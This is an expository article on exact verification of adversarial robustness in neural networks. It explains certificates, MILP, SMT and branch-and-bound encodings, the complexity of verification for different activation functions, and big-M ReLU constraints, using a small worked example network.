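# Exact verification of adversarial robustness in neural networks with gates, masks and non-ReLU activations

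## What an exact robustness certificate says

Exact verification of adversarial robustness uses mathematical proof to determine whether any small change to an input can alter the class that a neural network assigns to it. Such a network, called a classifier, takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. A verifier is a program that reads the trained network and a description of the allowed changes, then looks for either a proof that no allowed change alters the class or an allowed change that does. The methods come from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that programs and circuits meet their specifications.

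An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly, often by too little for a person to notice, so that the network assigns it a different class. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing the problem in 2014. Such inputs are easy to find. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the usual attack as a variant of gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks, and recount how defences against one attack have repeatedly failed against the next. A proof that covers every allowed change also holds against any future attack limited to those changes.

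Robustness is also one of the few properties of an image classifier that we can state precisely enough to prove. Nobody can define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that if we could, we would probably not need the network. Robustness only compares the network's output on one input with its output on nearby inputs, so its definition does not need to specify what a dog looks like.

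### The claim and its reach

The claim starts from one input x* and a radius ε. The adversary may choose any input in the perturbation set, which is usually the box ‖x − x*‖∞ ≤ ε, where each coordinate of x is within ε of the matching coordinate of x*. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, the input is a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.1. That box contains far too many images to run through the network one at a time. Whoever states the claim chooses ε. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) warn in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a negligible ε gives a result of little value, while a very large one admits inputs so different from the original that a change of class is reasonable.

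The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a competing class. The network is robust if the margin against every competitor stays positive over the perturbation set. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, append the subtraction to the network as one more linear layer, so that only the signs of the outputs matter. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, combine all the conditions into a single output, which turns verification into a minimisation problem. If the minimum of that output over the perturbation set is positive, the network is robust, and the value measures by how much. If it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. If it is exactly zero, two classes tie. Szász and colleagues count a tie as robust, but Bunel and colleagues do not, which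 seems safer.

A certificate is a proof of this claim for one input, one radius and one network. The rules of the annual competition for verifiers, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) set out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, likewise define an "instance" as a property (for example one image and one ε), a network and a time limit. A hundred images need a hundred proofs, and if someone retrains the network, none of those proofs covers the new version. When researchers quote a robustness figure for a whole network, it is normally the share of test images that a verifier certified at some ε. A global guarantee would have to cover every pair of inputs within ε of each other, which is impossible for an ordinary classifier because some of those pairs fall on opposite sides of a class boundary. The global methods that Cullen and colleagues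 describe avoid this problem by letting the classifier abstain near its boundaries.

The certificate also doesn't show that the predicted class is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs the same class for everything, which can be certified at every input but is nearly worthless. An input that an attacker has already altered can also be certified for the wrong class. They conclude that certificates may currently offer "more security theater than actual security". I think the objection is strong for a deployed system, where nobody knows the true class of an incoming image, and much weaker for a test set with known labels, a distinction they also draw. Rotating or shifting an image usually moves it outside the box the certificate covers. The proof also concerns a function on real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds, and Szász and colleagues show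 that an attacker can exploit this difference.

### Soundness, completeness and the three verdicts

A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust network robust. It is complete, or exact, if it always returns either a proof of robustness or a real counterexample, given enough time. Meng and colleagues describe soundness as ruling out missed violations and completeness as ruling out false alarms.

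Papers define completeness somewhat differently. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns "true" whenever the network is robust. An ordinary attack program meets this definition if it reports "robust" whenever it finds no adversarial example, because a robust network has none. But a "robust" answer from such a program proves nothing, so completeness is useful only together with soundness.

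An exact verifier can end in three ways:

- **Robust.** It has a proof that the margin stays positive on the whole perturbation set.
- **Counterexample.** It returns an input in the set at which the margin is not positive.
- **Unfinished.** Time or memory ran out, and the network may or may not be robust.

In the 2026 competition, a correct verdict of either robustness or violation earned 10 points, an unfinished run earned none, and a wrong verdict lost 150. A claim of violation is much easier for an outsider to check than a claim of robustness, because anyone can run the network on the input given as a counterexample. When two tools disagreed, the organisers therefore put the burden of proof on the tool that claimed a violation.

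Unfinished runs are hard to avoid. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so every known exact method takes time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units. The original input is (1, 0) and ε is 0.5, so x1 ranges over [0.5, 1.5] and x2 over [−0.5, 0.5]. Each hidden unit first computes a weighted sum, its pre-activation:

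- z1 = x1 − x2
- z2 = x1 + x2 − 1

Each unit then applies the activation function ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one by zero. There is one competing class, and the margin against it is

- m = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 0.25

At the original input z1 is 1, z2 is 0 and the margin is 1.25.

Interval arithmetic takes the least computation of any way to bound m. It carries a lower and an upper limit through each operation. Over the box, z1 lies in [0, 2] and z2 in [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs, the ranges are [0, 2] and [0, 1]. The smallest margin within these ranges is 0 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.75, so interval arithmetic does not prove robustness.

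It gives no counterexample either. A margin of −0.75 requires both z1 = 0 and z2 = 1, but z1 = 0 only at the corner (0.5, 0.5) and z2 = 1 only at (1.5, 0.5), so no input in the region gives that margin. Interval arithmetic misses this because it keeps a range for each quantity and drops the relations between them. Albarghouthi gives the extreme case of a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1].

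To get the true minimum, notice that z1 is never negative on the box, so ReLU(z1) is simply z1. Only z2 changes sign, which makes its unit an unstable one, and there are two cases:

- If z2 ≤ 0, the second ReLU outputs 0 and m = x1 − x2 + 0.25. The smallest value is 0.25, at (0.5, 0.5).
- If z2 ≥ 0, the second ReLU outputs z2 and m = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.25 = 1.25 − 2·x2. The smallest value is again 0.25, anywhere on the edge x2 = 0.5.

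The true minimum is 0.25. The network is robust, and the cheap bound cannot show it.

### Encodings and relaxations

The case analysis worked because it described the network exactly. An encoding is a set of constraints whose solutions are exactly the network's input-output behaviours. Albarghouthi splits this into two conditions. Every real run of the network satisfies the constraints, which makes a proof valid, and every solution corresponds to a real run, which makes a counterexample real. A relaxation meets only the first condition, so it contains every real behaviour and some impossible ones. A positive minimum over a relaxation still proves robustness, but a negative minimum may come from a behaviour the network cannot produce.

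Bunel and colleagues describe a tighter relaxation than the intervals above, taken from Planet, an early verifier by Ehlers. It replaces each unstable ReLU by a triangle, the region between the bent graph of the function and the straight line joining its two ends. For z2 in [−1, 1], the output r2 of the second unit must then satisfy r2 ≥ 0, r2 ≥ z2 and r2 ≤ (z2 + 1)/2. Minimising z1 − r2 + 0.25 under these constraints gives −0.25, at the corner (0.5, 0.5). This bound is better than −0.75 but still negative, so it does not prove robustness. At this corner z2 is 0, so the real unit outputs 0, whereas the triangle permits 0.5. The actual network has a margin of 0.25 there, so this is a false alarm. The remaining gap arises because the triangle allows points that are not on either linear piece of the ReLU. An exact method must exclude those points, and there are three established ways to do so.

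### MILP, SMT and branch and bound

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For verification, each unstable unit gets a variable that is either 0 or 1 to indicate which linear piece applies, and "big-M" constraints switch the matching equations on or off. The example needs one such variable, for z2. A general-purpose solver then minimises m and returns 0.25. Very good solvers already exist, but the number of combinations they may have to search doubles with every unstable unit.

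Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) treats the same problem as a yes-or-no question. The verifier writes a logical formula that joins arithmetic statements with "and", "or" and "not", adds the statement m ≤ 0, and checks whether any values make the whole formula true. If so, those values contain a counterexample, and if not, the network is robust. In the scheme that Albarghouthi presents, one part of the solver treats each inequality as a true-or-false symbol and proposes a consistent choice, and a second part checks whether the chosen inequalities can hold together. If they can't, the solver rules out that choice and tries another. In the example, choosing z2 ≤ 0 together with m ≤ 0 forces x2 to be at least x1 + 0.25, hence at least 0.75, which is outside the box. Choosing z2 > 0 forces x2 to be at least 0.625, which is also outside, so no counterexample exists. Albarghouthi notes that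 for linear arithmetic the problem is equivalent to MILP, but SMT has the advantage that it can mix in other theories, such as machine arithmetic or text strings.

Branch and bound starts with a lower bound on the margin over the whole box that is quick to compute. If the bound is positive, the network is robust on the box and the algorithm stops. Otherwise it splits the problem into parts, bounds the margin on each part and discards every part whose bound is positive. It returns "robust" when no parts remain, or a counterexample as soon as it finds an input whose margin is not positive. Splitting the example on the sign of z2 gives the two cases above. In the first, even interval arithmetic gives a bound of 0.25. The second needs a bounding method that lets x1 cancel between the two sums.

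The algorithm can also split the input range. If it cuts the range of x1 into strips of width w, interval arithmetic gives a bound of 0.25 − w on each strip, so five equal strips are enough. Bunel and colleagues found that input splitting worked very well on small problems with few inputs but was often inadequate for large networks, where they preferred to split on the ReLUs.

These approaches overlap heavily in practice. Bunel and colleagues showed that two early SMT-based verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, are special cases of branch and bound, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) extends that view to the current leading tools. The approaches have converged mostly because solving a complete encoding becomes too slow on large networks, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains, whereas branch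 and bound can use a fast relaxation and split only where a false alarm arises. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines layer-by-layer bounds with branch and bound and also uses a MILP formulation for smaller networks.

### The steps in order

To verify a network with activations other than ReLU, or with gates and masks (factors computed from the input that pass, block or scale signals), the user first states the claim, which specifies the input, the radius and the margin. The usual format is VNN-LIB, a standard language for such claims, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) gives it a formal grammar and semantics. In the competition the file describes a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that none exists and the claim holds. The user then checks which of the network's operations have an exact encoding, and encodes those exactly and the others with a relaxation plus splitting. A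 solver runs on this encoding until it reaches one of the three verdicts. The user still has to compare the answer with the network as it actually runs, by executing any counterexample and checking whether a proof still holds under rounding. If the solver keeps running out of time, the remedy is often to change the training, with a choice of activation, weights and structure that leaves fewer units unstable.

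## Checking whether a network's activations allow an exact encoding

Before writing any constraints, the user lists every operation the network performs between its input and its scores. Adding signals and multiplying them by trained weights are linear operations, which the solvers handle exactly. The remaining operations fall into four classes, and the class determines what exact verification can mean:

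- **Piecewise linear or piecewise constant.** ReLU, max-pooling, step functions and hard gates follow a straight line on each of finitely many pieces.
- **Polynomial.** This class covers squares and products of two signals that both vary with the input. Division also belongs here, because y = a/b is the polynomial equation y·b = a for non-zero b.
- **Built from the exponential.** Sigmoid, tanh, softmax and SiLU are the common cases.
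- **Finite-precision arithmetic.** This is any of the operations above as a computer carries it out, on numbers with a limited number of bits.

A single sigmoid in a ReLU network puts the whole network in the exponential class. A product of two signals is piecewise linear if one of them is a hard gate, because the result is either the other signal or zero. If both signals vary continuously, the product is at least polynomial.

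### Piecewise-linear networks

The results below concern the problem of deciding whether a counterexample exists, which is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. For ReLU networks the certificate is an activation pattern, one bit per unit that records whether its pre-activation is positive. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) retell the argument in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*. Fixing the pattern replaces each ReLU with either the identity or zero, which makes the network linear. Solving a linear program then shows, in polynomial time, whether some input with that pattern violates the claim. In the example network only the bit for z2 can vary, and its two values are the two cases worked through earlier.

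*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) extends this to every piecewise-linear activation by using a certificate that lists which linear piece each unit is on. The counterexample itself would be a riskier certificate because it is not guaranteed in advance to have a short description. Robustness is the complementary problem, where "yes" means that no counterexample exists, so it is in co-NP. The proof relies on a perturbation set with flat faces, such as a box. A Euclidean ball adds a quadratic constraint, so the proof doesn't apply without changes.

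Step functions jump, so some of their pieces have open ends. For example, sign(z) is 1 only for z > 0. The constraints then include strict inequalities, but linear systems with strict inequalities can also be solved in polynomial time. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) covers both continuous piecewise-linear activations and step functions with one definition. An activation is semilinear if its graph can be built from half-spaces using "and", "or" and "not". Wurm lists ReLU, leaky ReLU, sign and every step function with rational values as examples.

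NP-completeness also requires a proof that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of finding a true-or-false assignment that satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". In Wurm's construction, each variable becomes an input z. Two ReLUs compute a "true" signal that rises from 0 at z = 0.5 to 1 at z = 1, and two more compute a "false" signal that rises from 0 at z = 0.5 to 1 at z = 0. Each clause adds its three signals and caps the sum at 1, and the network outputs the total of these capped sums. When every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of satisfied clauses. Rounding other inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output.

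To turn this into a robustness question for a formula with c clauses, we set the margin to (c − 0.5) minus the count of satisfied clauses and allow every input within 0.5 of (0.5, …, 0.5). The margin is negative for some allowed input exactly when some assignment satisfies all c clauses. An exact verifier that always ran in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT, and so every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

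Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in both halves of the original NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues. They traced the hardness to the number of ReLU units and showed that it arises even when all the weights and biases take only three distinct values. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) reduced this to one positive value, one negative value and zero. Wurm (2024) showed that verification takes polynomial time when the network has only identity units and no ReLUs.

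### Polynomials and products of signals

Verifying a network that squares a signal or multiplies two signals leads to the existential theory of the reals. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) defines this theory as the set of true statements of the form "there exist real numbers x1, …, xn such that …", where the condition joins polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". The class ∃ℝ contains every problem that a program can translate into such a statement in polynomial time. It includes NP and lies inside PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody has ruled out that ∃ℝ equals NP, but most researchers think it unlikely because problems in ∃ℝ seem to lack short certificates. For example, a network with margin (x² − 2)² for x between 1 and 2 has a single counterexample, the tie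 at x = √2, which no finite decimal can express.

Exact verification of networks with square activations is ∃ℝ-complete. The problem is in ∃ℝ because each unit contributes one polynomial equation. Hardness can be shown by reduction from a problem that Abrahamsen, Adamaszek and Miltzow proved ∃ℝ-complete, as Wurm recounts. That problem's variables lie between 0.5 and 2, and each constraint has the form a + b = c or a·b = 1. Square activations can compute products, because a·b = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2, so a network can output the sum of (a + b − c)² and (a·b − 1)² over all the constraints. This sum is the margin, and it reaches zero only if some input satisfies every constraint. The range from 0.5 to 2 is an ordinary perturbation set with centre 1.25 and radius 0.75. A bilinear layer, which multiplies pairs of signals directly, supports the same construction.

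The product causes the jump. Wurm found the jump even in networks of identity units when both the weights and the input are uncertain, because each unknown weight then multiplies an unknown signal.

∃ℝ-complete problems are still decidable, meaning that some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. Individual cases can also be easy. If squares replace both ReLUs in the example network, the margin is z1² − z2² + 0.25, which equals (1 − 2·x2)(2·x1 − 1) + 0.25. Neither factor is negative on the box, so the minimum is again 0.25. Verifiers rarely use such general algebra on large networks. Instead, they bound the products and split.

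### Sigmoid, tanh and the exponential

Nobody knows whether an exact algorithm exists for sigmoid and tanh networks. Tarski proved that real arithmetic with addition and multiplication is decidable, but whether it stays decidable with the exponential function added has been open since the 1950s. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connected verification to this problem in both directions.

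From networks to exponentials, the translation works one unit at a time. The sigmoid is σ(t) = exp(t)/(exp(t) + 1), so a unit with pre-activation t and output y contributes the constraint

(exp(t) + 1)·y = exp(t)

and a tanh unit contributes

(exp(t) + exp(−t))·y = exp(t) − exp(−t).

If sigmoids replace both ReLUs in the example network, the verifier looks for x1 and x2 in the box and outputs r1 and r2 such that

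- (exp(x1 − x2) + 1)·r1 = exp(x1 − x2)
- (exp(x1 + x2 − 1) + 1)·r2 = exp(x1 + x2 − 1)
- r1 − r2 + 0.25 ≤ 0

This is a statement in real arithmetic with the exponential, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would verify every such network. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues had already used this translation in *Verisig* (2018), and noted that the algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials in number theory, is true.

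The way back is harder. Suppose an exact verifier for these networks exists. Isac and colleagues use it to rebuild arithmetic with the exponential in three steps:

1. **Logarithm.** For x between 0 and 1, require σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x. Then ln x = a − 2b + ln(1 + x), because the other logarithms cancel. At x = 0.5 this gives 0 − 1.099 + 0.405 = −0.693, which is ln 0.5 up to rounding.
2. **Multiplication.** For positive numbers, w = u·v holds exactly when ln w = ln u + ln v. Separate cases handle zero and negative numbers.
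3. **Exponential.** The constraint (1 + x²)·ln y = 1 defines y = exp(1/(1 + x²)). Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that an algorithm for arithmetic with this restricted function would also settle arithmetic with the full exponential.

The term ln(1 + x) in the first step comes from a rarely used activation, NLReLU, defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1). The equivalence therefore holds for networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU. For sigmoid and tanh without NLReLU, only the first direction has been proved, so an algorithm for those networks might exist even if Tarski's problem turns out to be undecidable.

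Ivanov and colleagues also proved an unconditional result for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. Rescaling makes all the weights integers, and replacing exp(x) with a new variable then turns the exponentials into polynomials. The theorem requires e raised to each bias, and to each rescaled endpoint of the input ranges, to be rational. Although Ivanov and colleagues call such assumptions mild, a network with ordinary non-zero stored biases does not meet the condition, because those biases are rational and e raised to any non-zero rational number is irrational.

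Training shows a similar pattern. In *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR*, Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2023) linked the complexity of training sigmoid networks to the existential theory of the reals extended with the exponential function, and showed that training with sinusoidal activations is undecidable.

### Allowing a small error

There are two established ways around the open problem, and both accept a small error δ chosen by the user.

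δ-decidability loosens every constraint by δ. A solver of this kind returns one of two answers: either the original constraints have no solution, or the loosened ones have a solution. The first answer is a genuine proof of robustness, while the second may be a near miss. Ivanov and colleagues showed that sigmoid networks are δ-decidable by rewriting the network as a system of differential equations, which works because the sigmoid solves a quadratic one. An earlier theorem then applies, since a program can compute the sigmoid to any requested precision.

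The robust variant leaves a gap between the two answers. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, define it for general output regions, and for a margin it comes to this:

- The answer must be "yes" if some allowed input has a margin of at most δ.
- The answer must be "no" if every allowed input has a margin above 2δ.
- In between, either answer is acceptable.

A "no" answer still proves robustness because it rules out every margin of δ or less, but a "yes" answer guarantees only that some input has a margin of at most 2δ, and that input may not be a real counterexample.

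This problem is back in NP. The certificate is an input rounded to polynomially many digits. Because the activation's rate of change is bounded, enough digits keep the effect of rounding smaller than the gap, and a program can evaluate the network to the same accuracy. By the theorem, the problem is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid, GELU, SiLU (called Swish in the paper) and many other activations, even when no layer has more than six units. Isac and colleagues show that the tolerant approach also extends to claims with several linear conditions, because a few extra neurons can combine them. For example, −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) is at least zero exactly when a and b are both at least zero.

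Neither approach is strictly complete, but the incompleteness affects only networks whose smallest margin is close to zero. This seems a minor limitation, because rounding in the deployed network can also reverse a margin that small.

### Finite precision

A network running on a computer has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle a verifier could try them all, whatever the activation. Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear claims. The certificate is now an input, which the verifier checks by running the network. A box and a margin are linear conditions, so this result covers robustness. The same argument should apply to a sigmoid if the verifier knows exactly how the library computes it. The verification problem for a 32-bit sigmoid network is then in NP, although it may be undecidable for the ideal version.

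*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) gives a stronger hardness result, which some papers cite: verifying quantised networks (those with low-precision weights and signals) is PSPACE-hard. Alsmann and colleagues trace this to two features of the problem statement: the claim being verified may refer to individual bits, and the number of bits is part of the input. A width of one million bits takes seven digits to write, so a number of that width is exponentially longer than the description of the width. With a fixed format such as 32-bit floating point, verification stays in NP even when the claim refers to individual bits.

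However, encoding every rounding step takes a lot of computation. In 2020, methods for quantised networks could only handle significantly smaller networks than methods for real arithmetic could. Most verifiers therefore assume real arithmetic and leave rounding to a separate check.

### Narrow networks and the worst case

The older hardness proofs use at least one neuron per logical variable, so they left open whether narrow networks are easier to verify. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed that ReLU verification is NP-complete even with four units per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. Verification takes polynomial time with one unit per layer, and its complexity with two or three is still open.

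The proof encodes a 3-SAT assignment in the base-4 digits of the input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment true, false, true becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 0.453125. A gap of 1/4 separates numbers whose first digit is 1 from those whose first digit is 3, so a continuous function can read the first digit, and each group of layers processes one digit. Most numbers between 0 and 1 do not encode an assignment, so the network uses one unit per layer to carry an error signal that stays at zero only near valid encodings.

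*Iterated Narrow Networks* extends this by applying the same width-4 block repeatedly, as happens when a neural controller acts at every time step. Bournez and colleagues prove that if the number of repetitions has no limit, it is undecidable whether the network ever reaches a given region. So a small width or a small number of inputs does not guarantee fast verification. Input splitting may need exponentially many pieces in the width-4 construction, because the valid encodings can be as little as 2/4ⁿ apart for n variables.

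These theorems describe the worst network in a class, and their proofs use networks built to encode logic puzzles. The running time on a given network depends mainly on how many units are unstable over the chosen box. With u unstable ReLUs, there are at most 2ᵘ linear programs to solve, regardless of the number of stable units. The example network has one unstable ReLU, so it needs at most two. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) places the practical difficulty at networks with more than a few million neurons, far more than an exponential bound on all the neurons would suggest.

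Sigmoid networks can also be easy to verify, although no exact algorithm is known for the class as a whole. In the example network, z1 − z2 = 1 − 2·x2, which is never negative on the box. The sigmoid is increasing, so σ(z1) is at least σ(z2) and the margin is at least 0.25.

Exact verification can still be hard without unusual weight settings. Wurm reports a result by Soltanalian that, for ReLU networks whose weights and biases all receive random noise, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

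### Common activations by class

Hard tanh clips its input to the range from −1 to 1, so it has three linear pieces. Top-k keeps the k largest signals in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The comparisons that select those signals are linear, so top-k is piecewise linear once a rule for ties is fixed. SiLU, y = x·σ(x), can be written exactly as the constraint (exp(x) + 1)·y = x·exp(x).

GELU multiplies x by the Gaussian distribution function, an integral that the rewriting above does not cover. Many programs instead use a tanh-based approximation of GELU, which the rewriting does cover.

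Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. This preserves the order of the scores, so a verifier can delete a softmax in the last layer without changing the predicted class, but it must keep any softmax in an earlier layer.

"Proved" means that a theorem names the activation and covers it, and "follows" means that the entry depends only on the definition of the class. The complexity entries refer to the search for a counterexample.

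| Activation | Class | Consequence for verification | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Piecewise linear | Exact encoding; NP-complete | Proved |
| Leaky ReLU | Piecewise linear | Exact encoding; in NP | Proved |
| Hard tanh | Piecewise linear | Exact encoding; in NP | Follows |
| Sign | Piecewise constant | Exact encoding with strict inequalities; in NP | Proved |
| Top-k | Piecewise linear | Exact encoding; in NP | Follows |
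| Bilinear | Polynomial | Decidable; ∃ℝ-complete | Follows |
| Sigmoid | Exponential | Decidable if Tarski's problem is; robust variant NP-complete | Both proved |
| SiLU | Exponential and product | Decidable if Tarski's problem is; robust variant NP-complete | First follows, second proved |
| GELU | Gaussian integral and product | Exact case open; robust variant NP-complete | Robust variant proved |
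| Softmax, last layer | Exponential | Removable when only the predicted class matters | Follows |
| Softmax, inside the network | Exponential | Decidable if Tarski's problem is | Follows |

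## Encoding ReLU, other piecewise-linear units and step functions

To encode a piecewise-linear network, the user first needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each unit's weighted sum (its pre-activation) that hold for every input in the perturbation set. These limits show which units are unstable and supply the constants in the constraints for those units. Limits that are wider than necessary keep the encoding exact but make it slower to solve. If the limits are too narrow, the encoding excludes values that the pre-activation can take, and the solver may report that a vulnerable network is robust.

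### Bounding the pre-activations

Suppose the example network had a second hidden layer with one unit, whose pre-activation is t = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 0.25. This is the same expression as the margin, so its true minimum over the box is 0.25 and the unit is always active. Methods for computing ranges differ in whether they establish that the unit is always active, and in how long they take.

Interval arithmetic is the quickest way to compute the ranges. To find the lower limit of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower limit of its input and each negative weight by the upper limit, and it does the reverse for the upper limit. One pass through the network gives every range. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out that no method can do better in the first layer, because the inputs in a box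 vary independently. The ranges [0, 2] for z1 and [−1, 1] for z2 are therefore exact. In later layers the units share inputs, so the ranges tend to become too wide. For t, interval arithmetic gives [−0.75, 2.25].

Linear bound propagation keeps a linear function below and above each unit, where interval arithmetic keeps only two numbers. For the unstable unit, the upper function is the straight line along the top of the triangle relaxation, so ReLU(z2) ≤ (z2 + 1)/2. Substituting this line, and then the definitions of z1 and z2, gives

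t ≥ z1 − (z2 + 1)/2 + 0.25 = 0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2 + 0.25.

The smallest value of the right-hand side on the box is −0.25, which improves on −0.75 because x1 partly cancels between the two units. The method requires a backward pass of matrix multiplications for each layer that needs ranges, so the work grows roughly with the square of the depth.

The third option is to solve a linear program for each bound, minimising or maximising the pre-activation subject to the relaxed constraints of all earlier layers. For t this also gives −0.25, since only one unstable unit needs relaxing. In larger networks it can give tighter bounds than linear bound propagation, because it uses all the constraints on a unit at once instead of a single line above and a single line below. However, it requires solving two linear programs per unit.

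Keeping the 0/1 variables in these small problems gives the exact range. Only this method finds that t is at least 0.25, which makes the unit stable. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable units in earlier layers, but Tjeng and colleagues note that the user can stop the solver early and keep the best bound proved so far, which is valid even if it is loose.

Their own verifier first computes bounds with interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs only for units whose sign is still undetermined. Once a unit's lower bound l ≥ 0 or its upper bound u ≤ 0, tighter bounds would not change its encoding. On a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, this cut the mean time spent computing bounds from 7.7 to 3.4 seconds per image. When the verifier reused one set of bounds valid for all possible images, instead of computing bounds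 for each image, the mean time to solve the main problem rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

### Stable units need no 0/1 variable

If u ≤ 0, the ReLU always outputs zero, so the encoding is y = 0. If l ≥ 0, the encoding is y = z. Both equations are linear, so the solver does not need to branch on these units.

In the network above, with ε = 0.1, an average of 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs remained possibly unstable. The solver finished without splitting on any 0/1 variable for more than 95% of the images. A second network with the same layout but different training had 546 possibly unstable ReLUs and took an average of 136 seconds per image to verify, compared with 3.5 seconds for the first.

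### Four inequalities for an unstable ReLU

For an unstable unit, l is negative and u is positive. The encoding adds a variable a that is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

To prove that these describe ReLU exactly, take the two values of a in turn.

If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, which together with the first gives y = 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, so a = 0 corresponds to the flat piece of the ReLU. The fourth becomes 0 ≤ z − l, which holds for every z in the range.

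If a = 1, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with the second gives y = z. The first then requires z ≥ 0, so a = 1 corresponds to the sloping piece. The third becomes z ≤ u, which also holds throughout the range.

Every solution is therefore a real behaviour of the unit, and every real behaviour is a solution, with a = 0 for negative z and a = 1 for positive z. At z = 0 both values of a give y = 0, so the encoding needs no rule for ties. The variable a acts as a gate that z itself controls, whereas in a gated layer one signal controls whether another passes through.

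For z2 in the example network, l = −1 and u = 1. If r2 is the output, the inequalities are r2 ≥ 0, r2 ≥ z2, r2 ≤ a and r2 ≤ z2 + 1 − a, and the solver minimises z1 − r2 + 0.25. The solver usually begins with the linear relaxation, in which a may take any value between 0 and 1. The largest possible r2 is then (z2 + 1)/2, reached when a has the same value. This gives the triangle relaxation again, with its minimum of −0.25. Requiring a to be 0 or 1 splits the problem into the two cases worked through earlier and raises the minimum to 0.25.

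### What a large M does

The name "big-M" comes from a shortcut. Instead of computing l and u, the user can choose one large number M and write −M and M in their place. As long as M is at least as large as the true limits, the encoding remains exact and the MILP minimum remains 0.25. The relaxation deteriorates, though. In the example it now allows r2 to reach (z2 + M)/2, and its minimum falls to 0.25 − M/2:

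| M | Minimum of the relaxation | Minimum of the MILP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −4.75 | 0.25 |
| 100 | −49.75 | 0.25 |

When M is above 2, the relaxation is weaker than plain interval arithmetic. This hardly matters with one unstable unit, because a single split is enough to complete the verification. But with hundreds of unstable units, the solver can discard a case early only if the relaxation gives a good bound while most of them are still undecided.

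A large M also causes numerical errors. Solvers work with rounded numbers and accept a value such as a = 0.000001 as zero. If M is a million, a unit that is supposed to be off can then output 1 without violating r2 ≤ M·a.

Even a modest excess in M makes verification much slower. Tjeng and colleagues tested their verifier with M set to the larger of −l and u, as three of the four earlier MILP verifiers they discuss had done. For a unit with range [−9, 1], this gives M = 9, which lets the relaxed output reach 4.5 at z = 0, compared with 0.9 under the correct constants. On the 4,804-ReLU network, the change raised the mean solving time from 0.08 to 133 seconds and the total time per image from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds. Computing ranges took nearly all of that total, probably because the linear programs for the ranges contain the same loosened constraints.

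### Stronger constraints for a single ReLU

If only the range of z is known, no linear relaxation can be tighter than the triangle, which is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph (the smallest convex region that contains it). But z is a weighted sum of inputs with their own ranges, and Tjeng and colleagues observe that this information allows further constraints. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2020) derived these constraints in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*.

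Let the unit have weights w_i, inputs x_i and bias b. For each input, low_i is the end of its range that makes w_i·x_i smallest, and high_i is the end that makes it largest. An upper limit on y is then b·a plus one term per input, and for each input the user may choose either of two terms:

- w_i·(x_i − low_i·(1 − a))
- w_i·high_i·a

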